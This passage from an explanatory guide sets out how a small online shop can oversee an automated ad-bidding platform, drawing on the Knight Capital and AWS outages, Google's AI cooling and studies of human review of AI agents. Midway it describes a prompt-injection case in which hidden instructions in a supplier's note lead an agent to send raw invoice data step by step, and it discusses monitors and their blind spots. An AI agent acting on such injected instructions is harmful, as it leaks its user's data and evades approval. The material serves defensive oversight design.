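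**Staged release** helps less than it seems to if someone reacts as soon as the data reveal a fault. Suppose a new bidding method halves the conversion rate. The shop loses about 23 orders before it can detect this, whether it tries the method in one campaign or in all ten. But if nobody looks for three days, the shop loses 30 orders with one campaign and 300 with ten. Stages are therefore most useful over weekends, and for problems that take weeks to appear, such as returned products. Staged release also delays good changes. If a new method would raise the conversion rate from 2% to 2.2%, and the shop tries it in only one campaign for three days, the other nine miss out on 54 orders.

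### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A company can release a change in stages and still learn nothing from the early ones. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, did this in 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Like the shop's platform, it acted without waiting for approval, though it didn't learn or optimise anything.

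To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August, Knight installed new code on a few of the router's servers each day from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. The function had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the part that kept count in 2005, and nobody had tested the function since. Installing the code in stages couldn't reveal these problems, because no orders for the new programme reached the market until 1 August.

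When trading opened that morning, the eighth server began sending a continuous stream of orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also hadn't connected the limit to the router, so it couldn't block any orders.

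Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running the old function too, which made the losses worse.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have spotted the server that had been missed, and that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check could have revealed that 212 orders had turned into millions, and it would have required no understanding of the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule requiring these controls.

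### Going back, pausing and stopping

Knight's attempted repair restored an earlier state that wasn't good. To avoid the same mistake, the shop should save a copy of its settings only after someone has checked the goal, the tracking and the limits. An automatic copy from the previous night might already contain the newsletter goal.

The trigger for an automatic return has to balance missed faults against false alarms. If the shop restored a campaign's settings whenever it brought in fewer than 10 orders in a day, chance alone would trigger this about 17 times a year across the ten campaigns. A threshold of 150 orders a day for the whole shop would almost never be crossed by chance, but a fault that stopped one campaign completely would not trigger it either. The shop could use the whole-shop threshold for the automatic return and alert the analyst when a single campaign is weak.

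**A pause when data are missing** would hold the bids steady while the ads keep running. A needless pause loses few orders, about 10 over six hours if the platform's changes normally bring in four extra orders per 1,000 clicks. The data can also be present but wrong. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, and the SEC found that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The shop's software should check when the data were recorded as well as whether they have arrived. Neither check would catch the double-counted orders, which arrive on time, so the software should also pause bid changes when the platform's count differs too much from the order book.

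**A stop switch** can stop only the optimiser, leaving the ads running on saved settings, or it can stop the ads as well. Stopping the optimiser is usually enough if its goal is bad, but the ads should stop too if spending is out of control. Stopping everything by mistake would cost the shop about eight orders, or $250 in profit, an hour, which is little enough to let any employee do it without asking. The shop should write down a few signs that require a full stop, such as $1,000 of spending in an hour. Otherwise, an employee who fears blame for lost sales may spend the hour looking for the cause instead.

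### An outage that the automation couldn't repair

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its automation removed the internet addresses for DynamoDB, one of its most widely used databases, in its Northern Virginia region. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this happened despite a safety check. AWS wrote the summary itself, but it is detailed and unflattering to the company.

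One program writes plans for directing traffic to the database, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. Before applying a plan, each copy checks that the plan is newer than the one in use. That night, one copy made this check and was then unusually delayed. During the delay, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the other copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was out of date. The deletion left the database without any addresses and stopped every copy from applying further plans.

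Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. They had to repair some of their internal tools in the process. Related problems in other services lasted until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the start. One of these had no established recovery procedure, so the engineers had to try several approaches before one worked.

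The safety check's result was correct, but it was out of date when the program acted. The shop could make the same mistake if its spending program checked the total at midnight and then approved the whole day's budget. The program has to check the total immediately before each new commitment. The shop should also make sure that its stop switch doesn't depend on the platform, and that someone can log in and pause the ads from another computer.

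The outage also showed that a false trigger can do harm. Another AWS system tests the servers that handle customers' traffic and removes any that fail. That morning, new servers went into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some failed their tests even though they were healthy, and the automation removed them, leaving customers with less working capacity. Engineers ended these errors by switching off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. and switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

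AWS said it would limit how much capacity this automation can remove at once. It also disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. The shop's protective software needs similar limits. For example, it might restore old settings at most once a day and call the manager if orders are still low afterward.

### Cooling under the operators' constraints

Google's data-centre cooling, which moved to direct AI control in 2018, is a more encouraging case. Operators set its safety constraints. According to Gamble and Gao, the system discards low-confidence actions. If it violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and the data centre can return to its earlier fixed rules. The handover is gradual so that equipment settings don't jump.

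Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings under the earlier recommendation system at around 40%, but the two figures may not be directly comparable. Gamble and Gao did not report how often the safety mechanisms intervened.

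This arrangement works for cooling because the old control rules can run a data centre safely all night. Some systems have no such fallback. For example, when AWS lost the addresses for its database, the automation had no safe state to return to.

Later trials show how hard it is to write good limits. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system in two facilities, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. (In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions.) The AI and an ordinary rule-based controller alternated days for three months. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

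The AI controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results, such as temperatures and flow rates. The building managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a limit, but they struggled to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, which at times left the AI with no permitted action. Others blocked sensible actions that the ordinary controller was taking. The researchers found these problems partly by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with the equipment supplier to relax the limits. The shop could similarly check which good changes its limits have blocked.

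Less is known about Google's own data centres after 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials in the two facilities as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, and doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9% more energy than their computers needed, but it doesn't mention AI control of cooling. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence that direct control worked for several months, but they reveal little about later years.

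### Can an automated checker replace a person?

At Google's data centres, the local control system checks cooling instructions automatically, day and night, with no lapses from fatigue. In tests with dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check caught far more of them than human testers did. Speed can matter even more than accuracy. At Knight Capital, a five-minute delay while a person understood the problem and reached the switch would have cost the firm about $50 million.

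A checker's main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the optimiser. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on actions because the software only had to compare a proposed setting with a fixed number. For the limits on results, the software had to predict what would happen using the AI's own model. Even with a safety margin for uncertainty, those limits would hold only if the model was right. At the shop, a $1.50 cap on bids will hold even if the platform's forecasts are wrong, but a rule that each bid must bring in orders for under $50 won't if the checker relies on those forecasts.

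A checker can miss many more errors when it relies on the same faulty data as the system it checks. Suppose a checker with good data catches 89% of wrong budget moves, so it should miss 11 out of 100. If half of those 100 come from faulty order tracking, and the checker reads the same faulty counts, it will miss all 50 of those and five or six of the rest. Giving the checker access to the order book would help more than making it more capable.

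A person may also notice a kind of problem that nobody wrote a rule for. A customer might mention on the phone that an ad promised free delivery. But the shop can't rely on this for bids, because nobody reads them. Knight's staff also missed 97 emails about a problem their software had identified.

A checker also can't take responsibility. It can block a false claim, but it can't answer to a regulator, compensate a misled customer or decide that the shop should stop selling the product. American market rules make a named person responsible by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify every year that its controls comply. That signature doesn't make the limits work. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. He certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice that this differed from what the rule required.

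The shop can let software check bids without a person, as long as it uses independent data or fixed numbers. Somebody still has to be responsible for those numbers and notice when they have become wrong.

### Who watches the limits

According to the SEC, Knight's first review of its controls largely listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it didn't find the missing control. After the loss from test data in 2011, Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether others could send wrong orders too.

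The shop's manager should be responsible for the limits, and the analyst shouldn't be able to loosen them alone, because a higher cap can make the analyst's results look better. The manager also has sales to worry about, so someone without a sales target should check her. The bookkeeper is a good choice, since she already sees the advertising invoices and the order book. Once a month, she could compare the current limits with a saved copy and work out how much the shop would lose in a day if its cost control failed.

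That amount can change even if nobody touches a setting. If normal spending falls to $4,000 a day in January, a cap of $12,000 exposes $8,000 instead of $2,000. The provider might also change how far it can exceed a daily budget. The bookkeeper should also check how often the platform reached each limit. If it reaches a limit every day, the limit may be too tight, or the platform may be moving in a direction the shop doesn't want. A limit it never comes near may be too loose, as the daily budgets on Meta were.

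Anyone at the shop should be able to tighten a limit immediately, but loosening one should take two people. Temporary increases also need an end date. If the manager raises the cap to $20,000 for a Saturday sale, the software should return it to $12,000 at midnight, because she may have forgotten about it by Monday.

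## Designing the remaining reviews and testing them

With limits in place, few decisions at the shop still wait for a person, so the shop can design each review carefully and test whether it works.

### Approve a plan, then limit the total

People reject an AI agent's plans far more often than its single actions, so the manager should approve one plan a month instead of a stream of small changes. The plan should state the goal, the budget, the products to advertise and the date it expires. Software can then compare each change with the plan and send her any that fall outside it.

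A series of steps that each follow the plan can still produce a result that doesn't. Suppose the platform is allowed to move up to $200 a day into the winter coat campaign, which starts at $1,000 a day. No single move looks unusual, but after 20 days the campaign could be spending $5,000 a day, half the shop's budget. The plan therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem a cumulative authorization failure. In its main example, a user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so someone who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

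### Show the consequence as well as the command

To find out what an approval screen should show, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 people to make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests. Half of the 960 requests were harmful. Each person used one of four screens, and the two most detailed contained the same facts. One listed the facts in chronological order, while the other combined them into a statement of the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor.

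| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

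Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may not have helped. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

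The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and refusal rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more harmful requests and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a harmful request does at least 19 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. A false advertising claim could easily do that much harm, but a poor bid wouldn't. Refusal rates would probably fall, though, because people who rarely see harmful requests tend to refuse fewer requests of every kind. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

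The consequence screen was designed to repeat the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to evidence. For the shop's double-counted campaign, a basic approval prompt might show only the $1,000 budget increase. A better one would also show the manager's instruction to favour campaigns with more paid orders, where the $1,000 would come from, and both order counts (24 from the platform and 12 from the order book). If the order book was out of date, the screen should mark the order-book count as missing.

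These facts have to come from records the platform doesn't write, since a confident but wrong summary could mislead people more than a bare command.

### When a clearer screen makes people overconfident

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

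The next study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People who accepted a wrong answer often said its process had seemed reasonable. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format came with different tasks.

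For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around that list and linked each item to the evidence. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful improvement. They found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, though this difference could be due to chance. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary record. Green ticks beside the requirements may have raised their confidence, because the researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, even where that account was wrong.

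The shop should therefore choose its approval screen by counting the errors employees catch with it, not by how fast they work or how certain they feel. It should also keep the platform's own ticks, such as "within target cost", off that screen.

### Judge first, and have time to refuse

A reviewer who reads the platform's explanation first may check only whether it sounds sensible. The employee who monitors the budget split could instead start with each campaign's sales in the order book and write down which campaigns deserve more money before she looks at the platform's latest split. She would rank the campaign with 12 orders last, and would then be surprised to see that the platform had given it another $1,000 a day.

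Some evidence supports judging first, but it doesn't come from platforms like this one. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI. Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting the AI's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing for AI agents but didn't test it. Judging first also takes longer, so the shop should save it for large decisions.

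Reviewers who are short of time may try to check too much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using their knowledge of the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. These impressions don't show how many errors each approach caught, but they suggest that the employee checking the shop's weekly ads could begin with claims about safety, price and delivery. The employee could also split the 3 hours and 20 minutes over two mornings.

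*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop a system or reverse its actions. At the shop, refusing an ad should take no more effort than approving it, and the old ad should keep running in the meantime. The shop should also record how often someone overrules the reviewer.

### An alarm that rings 15 times a day

The shop could use an alarm to flag suspicious changes among those that go ahead without approval. Suppose the alarm covers 250 actions a day, made up of the 240 bid changes and a new budget for each of the ten campaigns. If 1% are wrong, there are 2.5 errors and 247.5 good actions a day. An alarm that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good actions will ring for about 2.3 errors and 12.4 good actions. Only about two of the roughly 15 alarms a day will be for real errors.

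These rates are realistic. Hossain and colleagues built an automated monitor that flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 harmless requests. About 96% of its alarms were real, but only because half the test cases were violations. At the shop's error rate, it would raise 12 or 13 alarms a day, about 18% of them real. Before buying a monitor, the shop should ask what share of the cases in the seller's test were errors.

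A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. The figures below assume that suspicion scores for good and wrong actions follow bell curves, spaced to match the 90% and 5% above.

| Good actions wrongly flagged | Errors caught | Alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Errors missed a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 73% | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 90% | 14.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
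| 20% | 98% | 52 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Making an alarm more sensitive can reduce the number of errors a reviewer stops, because she has less time to check each alert. Suppose an employee has 30 minutes a day for alerts. She can spend about seven minutes on each when the alarm flags 1% of good actions, two minutes at 5%, and 35 seconds at 20%. If she recognises 80%, 60% and 20% of the real errors among them, respectively, she would stop about 1.45 errors a day at the 1% setting, 1.35 at 5% and 0.5 at 20%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly concludes that when people reviewing coding agents get tired, sending them every action is less safe than sending them fewer.

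The shop could also limit the alarm to the ten budgets, so that it would ring about four times a week at the original setting. Fixed limits are a better check on bids, because the platform has often replaced a bid by the time someone investigates it. A separate alarm could compare the platform's order count with the order book.

AI models are still unreliable at choosing which decisions a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions, using users' later objections to identify decisions that had needed checking. The best model scored only about 0.52 out of 1 at finding them.

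### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Airports have long used planted errors to test security screeners. Software adds fictional images of guns, knives or explosives to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The screener then learns that the image was a test. Screeners get practice with threats they might otherwise never see, and the airport can measure how many they catch.

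*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who approve AI agents' actions at banks. A bank would occasionally insert a proposed action that was materially wrong but harmless, block it from taking effect, and record whether the reviewer caught it. The paper is a working draft and leaves open whether such tests predict how people will handle unusual cases in real work.

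Each week, the shop could add one false ad to the ten real ones, such as an ad that promises free delivery when the shop charges $5. A program outside the platform must block the false ad even if the employee approves it, and keep her answer out of the data the platform learns from. She should know that some ads are tests, but not which ones.

If the reviewer catches 20 of 50 seeded errors over a year, her estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. That interval rules out a true rate of 90%, but not 50%. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%, but seeding that many at one a week would take almost four years.

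The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 25 of the seeded ads contained a wrong price and the other 25 made an exaggerated claim about the product, she might have caught 18 of the wrong prices but only 2 of the exaggerated claims. The shop should then change how she checks claims, perhaps by putting the product specifications beside the ad.

Each seeded error needs a clear right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged how risky 125 agent actions were, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the shop planted a budget increase that was merely "too large", the test might measure a difference of opinion.

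Seeding changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. One false ad among 11 makes errors much more common than usual, and reviewers tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the employee can't tell tests from real errors, seeding may help her catch both, but her 40% catch rate may not last if the tests stop.

The method works less well for rare decisions. If the manager caught all five seeded requests to raise the spending cap, her true detection rate could still be as low as 57%. Those tests are useful mainly as practice. To test monitoring, the bookkeeper could put a wrong order count in a copy of the Monday report and record how long it takes someone to notice. She should never put it in the live data, because the platform would act on it.

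An employee could catch every seeded error by refusing every ad, so the shop must also count wrongful refusals. If she refuses 20 of the year's 500 real ads and a colleague finds that 15 were fine, she has wrongly refused about 3% of the good ones. Punishing her for missing seeded errors would raise that rate. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use of the results. After a poor result, the shop should first check whether she had enough time and the right information.

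### Practising the stop

A stop switch also needs testing, preferably at an awkward time. Suppose the shop sends a test alert early on a Sunday, when the manager is away. An employee takes 12 minutes to see it, 9 to log in from home, and 4 to pause every campaign and confirm that spending has stopped. In a failure like the one that cost a Meta advertiser $6,000 in an hour, those 25 minutes would cost $2,500. Pausing the ads for half an hour during the drill would lose the shop about $125 in profit.

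Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a request for help, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the system does in the meantime. Someone can answer an alert within a minute and still not know which settings are safe, so the shop's drill should include restoring saved settings and running a campaign by hand for a while.

Each drill should remove something people normally rely on, such as the manager's phone or the usual computer. The shop could run one twice a year, and whenever someone with access to the stop switch leaves.

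### Signs that review has become a formality

Between tests, the shop can look for warning signs in its ordinary records. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and how often reviewers override the system. None of these directly measures whether people catch errors.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such records are to interpret. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents over about seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, and comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Meanwhile, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

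Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals. But the agents also received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure code quality, so the rise may have been justified. The median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues more than slower reading.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How the shop could check |
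|---|---|---|
| She approves nearly everything | The proposals are good | Use seeded errors, and have a colleague re-check some approved ads |
| Approvals rise while comments and edits fall | The platform has improved | Compare errors in re-checked ads from early and late in the year |
| She decides within seconds | The ad is short, or she read it earlier | Seed errors that only the product specifications reveal |
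| She approves many ads in one burst | She has set aside time for them | Compare catch rates at the start and end of the session |
| A long queue suddenly disappears | She has returned from holiday and caught up | Compare her time per ad with a normal week |
| She can't explain a recent approval | She has seen many similar ads | Ask about a large decision on the same day |
| Managers overrule most of her refusals | The refusals were mistaken | Have someone without a sales target re-check them |

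Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own trends alongside defects found later. Rotation would be difficult at a small shop, since a new reviewer may not know the products. A monthly re-check by a second employee is more practical.

### When to change a decision's autonomy

If a reviewer misses most seeded errors, the shop can't count her approval as a safeguard. Under the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose, an agent whose actions people approve by reflex counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. But that doesn't justify giving the platform more freedom. If errors would be minor, the shop can drop the approval and rely on limits. If they would be serious, it has to improve the review, add an independent check or take the decision away from the platform.

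Before the shop gives the platform more autonomy, it needs evidence that the platform's proposals are rarely wrong. A run of approvals is weak evidence, so someone has to re-check a random sample carefully. If 300 re-checked proposals contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% error rate would produce an error-free sample of that size only about 5% of the time.

This standard would keep the weekly ad review in place for a long time. With the costs used earlier and a detection rate of 40%, the review pays for itself if more than about one ad in 345 is wrong. To show that the error rate is lower than that, the shop would need roughly 1,000 ads without an error, or two years' worth. Even if the detection rate were 28%, the low end of the interval, a $13 review would save about $31 if 1% of ads were wrong.

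The budget split is a better candidate. Suppose moves above $2,000 wait for the manager, and a re-check of 300 smaller ones finds no errors. The shop could raise the threshold to $2,500 for a month and keep re-checking. It shouldn't jump to $5,000, because it has little evidence about moves that large.

Evidence also becomes outdated. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, assurance about an agent lasts one month, or until a material change to its model, tools or controls. If the provider replaces the software that proposes budgets, the shop should return to the lower threshold and start counting again.

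Some events should reduce autonomy the same day:

- A serious error reaches customers without anyone at the shop noticing.
- The order book or another independent source stops working.
- A stop drill takes so long that a real failure could cost more than the shop can afford.

The shop should be slower to act on a small drop in test scores. If the employee catches 20 of 50 seeded errors one year and 15 the next, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall to 10 would be hard to explain that way. The shop should write down the thresholds for acting before it sees the results, and ask the bookkeeper to apply them.

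No test result should allow the platform to change its own goal, order tracking or spending cap without approval.
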